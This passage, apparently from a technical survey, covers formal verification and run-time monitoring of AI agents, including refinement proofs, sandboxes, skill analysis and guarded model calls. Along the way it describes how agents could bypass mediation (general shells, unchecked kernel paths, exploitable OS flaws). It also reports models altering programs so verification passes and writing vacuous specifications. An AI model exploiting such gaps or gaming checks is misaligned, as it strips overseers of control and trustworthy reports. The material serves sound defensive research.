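is the set of states that could explain the output y. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in this set were the true one, just as the car's monitor subtracted the distance sensor's possible error from its reading. If fog raises the camera's possible error to 3 m, an output of 13 m counts as 10 m and the car brakes. Miao and colleagues prove that this preserves the invariant if the set always contains the true state, and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

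The set's accuracy depends on the data used to learn it. Miao and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the set from 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. They then simulated a car following another car in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two standard vision networks, 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane, and the correction prevented 33 of these failures. It made those 33 runs only 2.8 per cent slower, so it did not achieve safety by constant braking. In the other 12, the true state was at times outside the computed set. The theorem's main condition is that the set contains the true state, but this held only 91.2 per cent of the time on separate test data, so the theorem gives no guarantee here. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, accordingly claim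 only that their version of the set contains the true value with high probability.

Another stand-in is a second source of information. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency brake that takes the median of three distance readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The median of three numbers never falls outside the range between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 1 m of the truth, the median is too, whatever the camera network outputs. The learned component therefore needs no contract, but the guarantees for the radar and the laser become part of the trusted base.

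The refund agent can use a second source in the same way. If the language model reads a complaint and reports that the customer has returned the goods, the monitor cannot verify this from the reply, but it can look up the return in the warehouse's records and refuse the refund if there is no entry. The check is right if the records are right, and premise 5 includes that assumption.

### Relations between runs

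Some conditions depend on comparing runs, so a monitor that observes only one run lacks the information to check them. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of information flow, and the confidentiality that SCIO\* protects is another.

Robustness and one kind of fairness both require the output to stay the same when the input changes in certain ways. A network is locally robust at a photograph if it gives the same answer for every slightly altered version. An agent treats customers fairly, in this sense, if it would have proposed the same refund had the customer's name been different.

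For robustness, a calculation can take the place of the missing runs. Suppose a small network decides from a photograph whether goods arrived damaged. It computes one score for "damaged" and one for "intact", and m(x) is the difference between them for photograph x. Suppose also that a number L is known such that changing the photograph by a distance of δ changes m by at most Lδ. Then

m(x) > Lε

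implies that every photograph within a distance of ε gets the answer "damaged" as well.

The bound L comes from the network's parameters. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix can stretch distances by at most a factor called its norm, and replacing negative numbers with zero never stretches them, so the product of the norms is a valid L. With three layers of norms 2, 1.5 and 1, the last of which computes the difference between the scores, L is 3. If the scores are 2.3 and 1.1 and ε is 0.3, then m is 1.2 and Lε is 0.9, so the inequality certifies the answer. If m were only 0.5, the inequality would not certify the answer, and the agent could pass the photograph to an employee.

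The monitor can compute L in advance, so it needs only one comparison per photograph. The stand-in implies the contract, so premise 2 holds if the calculation is right. The calculation is ordinary code, so a verifier such as Dafny can prove it correct, but the proof must account for rounding errors.

The product of the norms usually overestimates how much the network can stretch distances, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of layers, so the monitor rejects many answers that are robust. A more exact solver would reject fewer, but it may take minutes. The shop also needs the network's parameters, which the provider of a commercial model may keep secret. The certificate covers only small changes to the pixels, and a photograph of the same parcel from another angle differs by far more than ε.

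There is no comparable distance for a language model's treatment of names. The agent could rerun the model with a few other names and compare the results, but this covers only the names it tries, and a model whose answers vary randomly may give two different refunds for the same name. It is better for the known code to replace the customer's name with a placeholder before it calls the model. Two complaints that differ only in the name then produce the same prompt, and a proof about the known code establishes this for all names. The model can still react to an address or wording that suggests where the customer comes from, so the proof covers only the information that the code removes.

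### Rates of failure

A monitor can enforce a limit on failures it can recognize. For example, if at most one refund in a hundred may exceed 25 euros, the monitor counts the refunds and blocks any that would break the limit. It cannot check the claim "the model proposes a wrong refund at most 1 per cent of the time" in the same way, because it cannot recognize a wrong refund. Even if it could, no single error would contradict the claim.

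Testing can support such a claim before the agent goes into use. ScenicProver attaches a probability and a confidence level to each contract. A test procedure is sound at confidence c if the lower bound it reports for the probability of meeting the contract is correct in at least a fraction c of the cases in which someone carries out the procedure. If all of n random tests succeed, the lower bound is

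p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

If the true probability of success were below p, a run of n successes would have a probability of less than 1 − c. With 1,000 successful tests and a confidence of 99 per cent, p is 99.54 per cent. Raising p to 99.99 per cent at the same confidence would take about 46,000 tests without a failure.

The tool then combines the bounds for different components. If one component meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If the separate bounds have confidence c₁ and c₂ and the evidence for them is independent, the combined bound has confidence c₁c₂. For example, if two components each have a bound of 99 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, the probability that both meet their contracts is at least 98 per cent, with about 99.8 per cent confidence.

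Vin and colleagues avoid some tests by proving part of the contract. In 35 per cent of the simulated traffic scenes, the conditions for both the radar and the laser held, so the argument about the median applied and those scenes needed no simulation. After eight hours of testing the remaining scenes, the tool established that the emergency brake keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent after eight hours of testing the whole system without the proof. For a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the figures were 99.81 per cent with the proof and 99.61 per cent without it. Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them.

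The bound for the brake still allows more than one failure in twenty scenes. It also applies only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The bigger problem for the refund agent is that the tests must come from the same distribution as the cases in use. A customer trying to cheat the shop does not pick complaints at random, and one who finds a wording the tests missed can use it every time.

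Estimates can also come from the agent's own operation. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a proof of concept, watches an agent and builds a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The developer defines the states by hand. In the paper's example, an agent that repairs software forms a hypothesis about a bug, then searches the code in 75 per cent of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25. A standard probabilistic model checker uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will fix the bug and the expected number of further steps. If the expected number of steps is very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the system can stop it.

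This is useful for controlling costs, but it is a forecast rather than a check. The 75 per cent could come from 3 cases out of 4 or 300 out of 400, and a confidence level would express that difference, which the frequency alone does not. Past cases also provide little information about an action the agent has never taken.

Gradual verification inserts a check wherever a proof is missing, and *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (Toro, Olmedo and Ye, 2026) presents a small programming language that does the same for probabilities. A programmer can declare that a function returns a Boolean with probability 90 per cent and an error otherwise, or write a question mark in place of any type or probability. In one example, a company requires its login page to work 95 per cent of the time, but the page depends on an outside service that works only 90 per cent of the time. If the annotations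 between the two are question marks, the program passes the static check, and a run-time check then reports the conflict.

The run-time check has to compare whole distributions. Toro and colleagues illustrate this with a program that returns the number 1 with probability 1/3, the number 2 with probability 2/9 and the value "true" with probability 4/9. The declared type allows numbers a total probability of 1/3. Neither number's probability exceeds that limit, but their sum is 5/9. A check that followed a single execution could not detect this violation, so the language evaluates both branches of every random choice and adds up the results.

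A language model has far too many possible replies to evaluate them all, so the programmer can only declare how reliable the model is, and the language does not test whether that declaration is true. Because the language evaluates every branch, it also treats a program as endless if its number of random steps has no upper limit, which would include an agent that asks a model again until an answer passes. The calculus can still be used to work out what follows from declared probabilities. If each model call succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a task that requires 98 per cent reliability can depend on two calls (98.01 per cent) but not on three (97.03 per cent).

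### The meaning of a text

The refund agent also writes to customers. The monitor can test exactly whether a letter contains the order number, but checking whether the letter states the shop's refund policy correctly requires interpreting its meaning. An agent can use another model for this, which adds a second learned component to the trusted base. The alternative is to translate the text into logic and check it with a solver.

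Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which describes a system that Amazon Web Services now sells as part of its chatbot safeguards. Language models first translate a written policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion. If the three translations are logically equivalent, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

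In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park that charges 50 dollars, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and there is a 10 per cent tax. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents, each worth a dollar towards admission, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25 per cent off. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the senior discount reduces the low-season price from 37.50 dollars to 22.50, the fee raises it to 32.50, and the tax raises it to 35.75. With 15 credits, the visit costs 35.34 dollars, so the senior has enough. The solver found this possibility and reported that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the answer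 as correct.

To measure error rates, An and colleagues used 563 questions and answers about written policies, tested each three times and did not correct the translated rules by hand:

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Logic, one translation | 344 | 27 | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 396 | 30 | 32.4% |
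| Language model as judge, one verdict with extended reasoning | 671 | 49 | 55.0% |

They describe the system as more than 99 per cent sound, because only 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. They acknowledge that a system that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure. Premise 2 depends instead on the share of approvals that are wrong, which is 10 out of 179, or about one in 18. For the judge with extended reasoning, it is about one in 14. The translation into logic therefore makes approvals only slightly more reliable but much rarer. It also names the rules behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

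The errors come from the translation into formulas, since the solver's conclusions follow from the formulas it receives. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. Twenty approvals without an error are weak evidence, though. By the formula for successful tests, they would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of approvals are right. The people correcting the rules also had access to about two thirds of the test cases.

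In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test a translation from ordinary language into logic by turning the formula back into ordinary language, translating that into logic again and comparing the two formulas. They treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful. Agreement does not prove this, because both translations into logic may contain the same mistake.

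Sometimes there is no single correct translation. The airline's policy offers a refund if the flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway, and only the airline can settle that. The problem is also common in the benchmarks used to test translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which turns written rules about sequences of events into formulas, removed 48 per cent of the examples in existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or inconsistent.

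A correct translation can still miss part of what a letter conveys. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people regularly draw conclusions that do not logically follow from what they read. If the shop writes "some of the items in your order qualify for a refund" when all of them do, the sentence is true and a solver will approve it, but most customers will conclude that the other items do not qualify. The paper suggests using language models to look for such misleading statements, because the models tend to draw the same conclusions as people, but the check would then depend on a learned component again.

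### The properties compared

| Property | Example | Can a monitor check it? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable condition on one output | The refund is between 0 and 30 euros | Exactly | Reading the number correctly |
| Condition on one output that no program can decide | The script finishes on every input | Through a stand-in: it finishes on today's data within ten seconds | Losing some correct scripts |
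| Condition on the history | No refund before a lookup | Exactly | Every relevant action appearing in the trace |
| Obligation that known code can fulfil | Every refund appears in the ledger | Exactly, if the monitor can delay or insert actions | The ledger accepting the entry |
| Obligation that known code cannot fulfil | Every complaint is resolved | No | |
| Claim about the world | The distance estimate is within 1 m of the truth | Through a stand-in: other sensors, or the set of states that could explain the output | Known limits on the errors |
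| Robustness of a small network | Slight changes to the photograph would not change the answer | Through a stand-in: a certificate for this photograph | Access to the parameters, and a correct bound L |
| Fairness of a language model | Another name would not change the refund | Through a stand-in: the code removes the name from the prompt | No other clues in the text |
| Rate of failures that the monitor cannot recognize | At most 1 per cent of proposals are wrong | No, but tests in advance can give a bound | Cases in use resembling the tests |
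| Logical content of a text | The letter agrees with the refund policy | Through a stand-in: translation into logic | The translation, which led to one wrong approval in 18 |
| Effect of a text on its reader | The letter does not mislead the customer | No | |

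## Proofs that allow the model to return anything

The weakest contract for a language model guarantees only that the model returns some value of the declared type. If the refund agent asks for an integer, it gets an integer, which may be 20, 500 or −20. Every model meets this contract as long as the known code can convert the reply to an integer. The known code then has to be correct for every possible integer.

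### Havoc

A verifier represents such a call with a havoc statement. In Dafny this is an assignment with an asterisk on the right-hand side, which gives the variable an arbitrary value of its type:

```
method HandleComplaint(price: int, refunded: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= refunded <= price
  ensures total <= price
{
  var r: int := *;
  if 0 <= r <= price - refunded {
    total := refunded + r;
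  } else {
    total := refunded;
  }
}
```

The weakest precondition of a havoc statement requires the rest of the program to work for every value:

wp(r := *, Q) = for every r, Q.

With a price of p and d already refunded, the formula to prove is

for every integer r: if 0 ≤ r ≤ p − d then d + r ≤ p, and otherwise d ≤ p.

Both halves follow from 0 ≤ d ≤ p. Without the `if`, the formula would be d + r ≤ p for every integer r, which is false, so Dafny would reject the program.

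In the real agent, a call to the bodyless method `AskModel` replaces the asterisk. The method has no postcondition, which Dafny treats as `ensures true`, so the verifier can assume no more about the result than it can after a havoc statement. A `?` in Gradual C0 also guarantees nothing, but Gradual C0's verifier inserts a check that stops the program if it fails. In the Dafny agent, the programmer writes the check and the code that runs when it fails, and the proof covers both. A single proof therefore establishes premises 1, 2 and 3 for everything after the reply is converted to an integer.

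Training, prompting and capability affect only which integer the model returns, and the proof covers every integer. It also covers models whose answers are random, because the model still returns a single integer in each run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses the same idea for agents whose models write whole programs. It treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns well-typed programs, and proves that adding calls to the model to a programming language preserves every guarantee of the language's type system.

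### Two state machines

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply havoc to an agent framework, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. The model's output is an action, such as "refund r euros", from a fixed type. In state s, an action a produces a new state s′ and a boundary event e, which is what the framework does to the outside world. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step.

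The proof uses two state machines. The abstract machine is a simple description of safe behaviour, and the concrete machine follows the framework's actual operation. For the refund agent, they could look like this:

| | Abstract machine | Concrete machine |
|---|---|---|
| State | The total refunded | A list of payments with dates |
| Event after an accepted refund | Pay r | A request to the payment service for r euros |
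| Policy | The total is at most the price | The payments add up to at most the price |

Two states match if the payments in the list add up to the total, and two events match if the amounts are equal. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- R1: The two initial states match.
- R2: Whenever two states match and the concrete machine takes a step on action a, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching new state.
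- R3: If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Suppose the shop has refunded 50 euros and the programmer has forgotten the lower bound on r. If the model proposes −20, the concrete machine requests a payment of −20 euros and its list then adds up to 30. The abstract machine rejects the action and stays at 50. No abstract step matches the concrete one, so R2 fails and Dafny reports an error.

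The soundness theorem applies when these three conditions hold and the abstract machine satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions. Every step of the concrete machine then satisfies the concrete policy, whatever the model does. Moon and Varshney prove this by taking any run of the concrete machine and building an abstract run with the same actions. The initial states match by R1, and R2 lets them extend the abstract run one step at a time. The abstract run satisfies the abstract policy by assumption, so the concrete run satisfies the concrete policy by R3. Like the theorem for SCIO\*, this one covers every possible unverified component.

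The theorem applies to the outside world only if each of the agent's external effects corresponds to an event in the concrete machine. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity (premise 4) and do not prove it.

### The proof for PocketFlow

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge with that action's label to the next node. The verified version has four kinds of action and enforces three rules:

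- The agent reads files only inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on a fixed list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and a small piece of unverified code passes the model's actions to it. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python version with both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

The exact wording of the rules matters. The formal version of the first rule requires every recorded path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is `/work` and the program only compares characters, `/work/../private/list.txt` passes the check, although `..` leads out of the workspace. The program would have to resolve the path before checking it.

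The proof also covers only the concrete state machine, which leaves out timing and concurrency, so it does not rule out two copies of the refund agent paying at once. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) has a similar gap between proof and program. It verifies the small part of an agent framework that decides whether an effect may go ahead. The verified properties include that a stopped run releases no further effects and that an effect that needs approval waits for it. The main proof covers a formal model that mirrors the program line by line, and tests connect that model to the program itself. The work uncovered two real defects that earlier testing had missed.

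### A specification that passed although one condition was empty

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. A model that has seen a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program already does, bugs included. Moon and Varshney therefore put up an information barrier: the model that writes the safety property sees the interface and a template, but not the program. Each specification then has to pass three tests before the final proof attempt:

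1. Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails when a program removes almost all of its content. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand too little.
3. The proof fails when a language model adds a plausible mistake to it.

They tried this with and without the barrier on two programs, an agent that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. In all four runs, every path through the program passed the three tests and Dafny completed every proof. Checking a path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more than runs with it.

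One of the successful specifications was partly useless. The document agent keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only approved ones. The template had no field for documents, but it had one for tool calls, with the condition that every call be on the approved list. With the barrier, the model recorded each document read as a tool call, so the condition restricted which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the model's input showed that the program kept documents in a separate list, and the model left the list of tool calls empty. An empty list contains no unapproved calls, so the condition was trivially true and did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

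The three tests missed this because they damage the parts that support the proof and don't check whether each safety condition applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose another test, which checks that each condition's list can become non-empty in some reachable state. A simple version would have Dafny try to prove that the list is always empty, and would reject the specification if Dafny succeeds. Premise 5 requires the specification to be right, but this one was wrong, and the machine-checked proof hid the error.

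### Scripts and models in agent skills

In PocketFlow, the proof covers which tools the agent calls but not what happens inside them. Work on agent skills examines the tools' code. A skill is an add-on for an agent. According to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), it typically contains a text file of instructions called SKILL.md, scripts the agent can run, and resources such as templates.

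*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) presents a three-part method that treats the scripts and the model separately. Each skill has a manifest, which is a list D of the capabilities it declares, such as reading files in a certain folder.

A static analysis reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects that contains everything the script could do. It replaces actual values with summaries, so a file path becomes a pattern covering all the paths that might occur. A command that opens a file for writing adds "write to this path" to the set. A command that executes program text built while the script runs adds "anything", because the analysis cannot predict that text. The script passes if the set lies within D.

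Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request anything and does not analyze it this way. The dispatcher, the function that carries out tool calls, accepts only requests whose capability is in D.

Finally, a solver searches for a sequence of up to about 100 requests in which something in the world changes without a matching entry in the audit log.

In Metere's example, a skill fetches a web page and summarises it. Its manifest declares network access to one domain and read access to a cache folder. The analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator has to either declare write access or change the script.

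Metere concludes that the skill never exceeds D. The formal definition is too broad, because it also counts requests that the dispatcher refuses, and nothing can stop a model from making those. But the argument does support the more important claim that the agent never carries out an undeclared effect, provided the analysis and the dispatcher are correct.

The published software is weaker than the theory. It analyzes scripts by searching for text patterns, which can miss a command written in an unusual way, so the soundness theorem does not apply to this analysis. It looks for bad sequences by trying every possible one, which is feasible for eight requests and ten capabilities (11^8, or about 214 million sequences) but not for 100 requests and three capabilities (about 10^60).

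*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also proves that an analysis of skills is sound, within a simplified model of what skills can do. On 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the analysis raised no false alarms, but its reported score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones.

Checking scripts is not enough, because a skill's text also directs the agent. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill whose script only lists files that nobody has updated for a year, while its instructions tell the agent to delete any file that looks unused. An analysis of the script would find nothing wrong. Metere's dispatcher would block the deletions unless the manifest declared them, in which case the model would decide which files to delete.

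*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore has a language model translate the instructions into a simple formal language, then analyses the translation together with the scripts. The translation was correct for more than 92 per cent of steps. Together with further tests and manual review, this analysis identified 627 confirmed malicious skills among 66,157 in a public collection. The method is good for finding suspicious skills, but it cannot replace the dispatcher's check because it depends on a learned component.

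### Ways around the boundary

Premise 4 requires complete mediation, an old principle of computer security. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the checks. The "agent" here includes the model, the code that runs it and every process that either one starts.

The PocketFlow proof remains valid but no longer serves its purpose if the permitted tools include a general shell, which runs any command the model writes. The model can use the shell to print a file from outside the workspace. The framework records one call to a permitted tool and no file read, so all three rules hold. Moon and Varshney accept that, with a shell in the interface, the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on the shell.

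If the code inside one of the agent's nodes opens its own network connection, that connection bypasses the proof because the framework never receives an action to check. A permitted tool can do the same, unless an analysis such as Metere's has covered its code.

The proof relies on Python, the operating system and the hardware beneath the framework. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain administrator rights. A program that exploited such a flaw could bypass the framework's rules.

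Even listing all the paths is hard. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls. The first version of the paper counted 123 paths from agents to the system and reported that the kernel checked them all. A later version counted 59 and found that six of them reach protected resources without a check.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every action, but less clear for effect exclusivity. A path like one of Son's six may do no harm for years because no model finds it, but a more capable model might find it.

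### Narrow interfaces, sandboxes and their cost

Moon and Varshney address this by making the interface as narrow as possible and running the whole agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. If the refund agent's only actions are "look up an order", "refund r euros" and "send a letter", the model cannot express a request to delete a database. The sandbox limits the damage if something bypasses the framework.

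Sandboxes fail too. Anthropic restricts its own agents with sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on network traffic, and it reports that many of its most surprising security failures involved these restrictions.

Some systems check actions closer to the operating system, so that an agent can keep using a shell. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's system calls, such as a request to open a file, and can block one harmful operation while the rest of the command continues. Fixed rules decide the common cases, but a language model helps judge the others, so premise 2 depends on a learned component in those cases. *Tether* (2026) uses a formal policy instead. For the policy in its experiments, a proof in Lean shows that seven safety conditions hold after any sequence of permitted actions.

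Narrow interfaces can make agents much less useful. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave two language models the same office tasks with different interfaces. One set of 174 tasks simulates a software company, and the other has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Interface | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional tasks, Opus 4.8 | Professional tasks, GPT-5.5 |
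|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that can use only the listed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell also used fewer tokens than the fixed list in every case. Part of the shell's large advantage on the software-company tasks may be due to the list, since that benchmark has no standard tools and the researchers had to write 60 of their own. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate the agent, and programs restricted to listed tools where security rules require a fixed list.

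*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that restricting coding agents to one tool changed their costs but not their success rates. However, that tool runs arbitrary code, so the result does not show that agents would do as well with a narrow interface. A narrow interface should limit agents with routine jobs the least. The refund agent needs only a few operations, whereas a programming assistant that could not run new commands would be much less useful.

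### Harms that permitted actions can cause

The method can rule out a payment over the limit, the deletion of a database or a message to an unapproved address, because the framework can recognise and refuse each of these actions. Moon and Varshney exclude properties of content from its scope, such as truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation. For example, the refund agent must be able to send letters, and a letter's type is just text. A proof can guarantee that the agent writes only to the customer who complained and sends at most one letter a day, but the letter may still falsely deny that the customer is entitled to a refund.

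Secrets can leak in the same way. Metere notes that a model can reveal confidential information in an ordinary reply to a user, which requires no declared capability. A person who reviews the agent's requests may also approve a harmful one because the model's explanation sounds convincing.

The model can also make mistakes without stating anything false. For example, it may propose paying 5 euros for every complaint when most customers deserve 30. The verified code pays the 5 euros each time because the amount is within the limits.

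## Contracts on single model calls with a proved fallback

In the Dafny version of the refund agent, a customer gets nothing if the model proposes 40 euros when only 30 remain. The agent could instead tell the model which condition failed, ask again, and fall back on a safe amount only after several bad answers. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a reusable component, a guarded model call with its own contract and proof.

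The method was designed for agents that improve themselves. A language model called the planner writes an agent program, runs it on examples, retrains the models that the program calls, and then writes a better version. A guarantee for such an agent has to hold after every round of retraining.

### The guarded model call

For the refund agent, a guarded call looks like this in simplified notation:

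```
function GuardedRefund(price, refunded, complaint) returns r
  requires 0 <= refunded <= price
  ensures  0 <= r <= price - refunded
{
  errors := "";
  repeat K times {
    prompt := MakePrompt(price, refunded, complaint, errors);
    r := ReadNumber(Model(prompt));
    if 0 <= r <= price - refunded { return r; }
    errors := the conditions that r failed;
  }
  return Fallback(price, refunded, complaint, r);
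}
```

Suppose the model first proposes 40 euros. This satisfies 0 ≤ r but violates r ≤ price − refunded, so the next prompt includes the rejected answer and the violated condition. If the model then proposes 25, the function returns 25. If all K answers fail, the function returns the fallback's result. Banerjee and colleagues set K to 5 in their experiments.

The fallback is an ordinary program that calls no learned model. Before the agent runs, Dafny must prove that the fallback meets the contract on every input that satisfies the precondition. Here it can simply return 0, and the formula to prove is

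0 ≤ refunded ≤ price ⇒ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ price − refunded.

### Why the contract survives retraining

The function can return a value in two places. In the first, the program has just tested the contract on that value. In the second, the value comes from the fallback, and Dafny has proved that the fallback meets the contract. If θ stands for the model's parameters, G_θ for the guarded call, P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, then

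for every θ and every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, G_θ(x)).

As in the havoc proofs, the planner can therefore retrain or replace the model without repeating the proof. The theorem also covers termination, since there are at most K attempts and the surrounding programs provably finish, but it assumes that the model replies. If a server never answered, the agent would keep waiting, so a real system needs a time limit and should count a late reply as a failed attempt.

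The argument requires a check that computes exactly the condition in the contract, so the contract must be free of quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there exists". It can contain only comparisons and calls to library functions on particular values, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A program can evaluate each part and combine the results. Banerjee and colleagues prove, by induction on the structure of the formula, that such a check accepts an output if and only if the output meets the contract. A contract like "for every order, the script calculates the right refund" would require infinitely many evaluations. A library function may still loop over a finite list, for example to test every line of an invoice, but the method then assumes that the function is correct.

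When Dafny verifies the rest of the agent, it uses only the contract of `GuardedRefund`, which establishes the precondition of `Pay`. The agent's overall specification may contain quantifiers because Dafny proves it in advance, so it doesn't have to be evaluated at run time.

The planner writes the contract for each model call, along with the prompt and the fallback. The contract has to be strong enough for the surrounding proof and weak enough for a simple fallback to meet. If the planner gets this wrong, Dafny rejects the program and the planner tries again using the error message. The planner is therefore not part of the trusted base, but the overall specification, which people supply, is.

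### A number clamped into range

One of the test tasks is to find a formula that fits noisy measurements. In an example, the hidden formula is f(x) = √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0, and the user already knows two lower limits that any answer must respect:

- f(x) ≥ x^0.8 when x ≤ 1
- f(x) ≥ √x when x ≥ 1

The planner defines a guarded call, `boundedParam(l, u)`, which gets a number from a small neural network and guarantees a result between l and u, provided l ≤ u. The fallback takes the network's last answer, y, and returns min(max(l, y), u). With limits of 0.5 and 0.8, it turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5.

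The planner's first program is a straight line, a·x + b, with both a and b from `boundedParam(0, 1)`. Dafny rejects it because the network could return 0 for both, and the line would then give 0 at x = 1, where the specification requires at least 1. The line would meet both limits with a = b = 1, but the proof has to cover every pair of values that the network might return.

The second program returns 0 when x = 0 and otherwise computes

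a·x^d, with a = boundedParam(1, 1.5) and d = boundedParam(0.5, 0.8).

For x between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so d ≤ 0.8 implies x^d ≥ x^0.8. For x ≥ 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power, so d ≥ 0.5 implies x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying by a ≥ 1 cannot make a positive number smaller. Dafny can therefore prove both limits before any training.

Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of √1.23 (about 1.109) and 0.5. If training had gone badly, the formula would have fitted the data poorly but still stayed within the limits.

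SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 such problems. PySR, an established tool for finding formulas, broke the user's limits on test data in 63 per cent of the problems, and an earlier method based on language models did so in 31 to 34 per cent.

### An annotator that cannot change the program

A second task is to add loop invariants and other hints to a Dafny program so that Dafny can verify it. Language models sometimes change the program itself, for example the initial value of a variable, so Dafny verifies an easier program than the one the model was given.

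The contract rules this out by requiring that the output can be parsed and that `noDiff(p, output)` is true, where p is the original program. The library function `noDiff` compares the structure of two programs and ignores annotations. The fallback returns p unchanged. Proving that this meets the contract requires `noDiff(p, p)` to be true for every program p. The user supplies this as an axiom, which Dafny accepts without proof.

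The agent built on this call makes up to five attempts and stores an annotated version in a variable `best`, which starts as p. On each attempt, it runs the verifier on the model's output. If verification succeeds, the agent returns the output; otherwise it updates `best` and includes the verifier's error message in the next prompt. The loop invariant `noDiff(p, best)` holds at the start by the axiom and afterwards because the agent stores only outputs that meet the contract.

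The agent may still return a program that fails to verify. The contract cannot guarantee success, because the fallback would then have to find the missing proof by itself.

The published agent contains another guarded call to repair outputs that have changed the program, but it can never run because the first call's contract already excludes such outputs. The example agents for mathematics and customer service have the same kind of unreachable repair call. Banerjee and colleagues credit specialised repair calls with much of SEVerA's improvement, but in these three agents contract violations can be repaired only through the feedback inside each guarded call.

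### Results on five benchmarks

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the percentage of cases that violated the specification in brackets. The first two rows are annotation tasks. In GSM-Symbolic, the model writes formulas that answer school mathematics problems, and the contract requires valid syntax. In τ²-bench, an agent talks to customers of a shop or an airline and uses tools to resolve their requests while following company policy. Its contract comes from Agent-C, an earlier system that checks sequences of tool calls, and the fallback transfers the customer to a human employee.

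| Task | Model alone | Best earlier method | SEVerA without contracts | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
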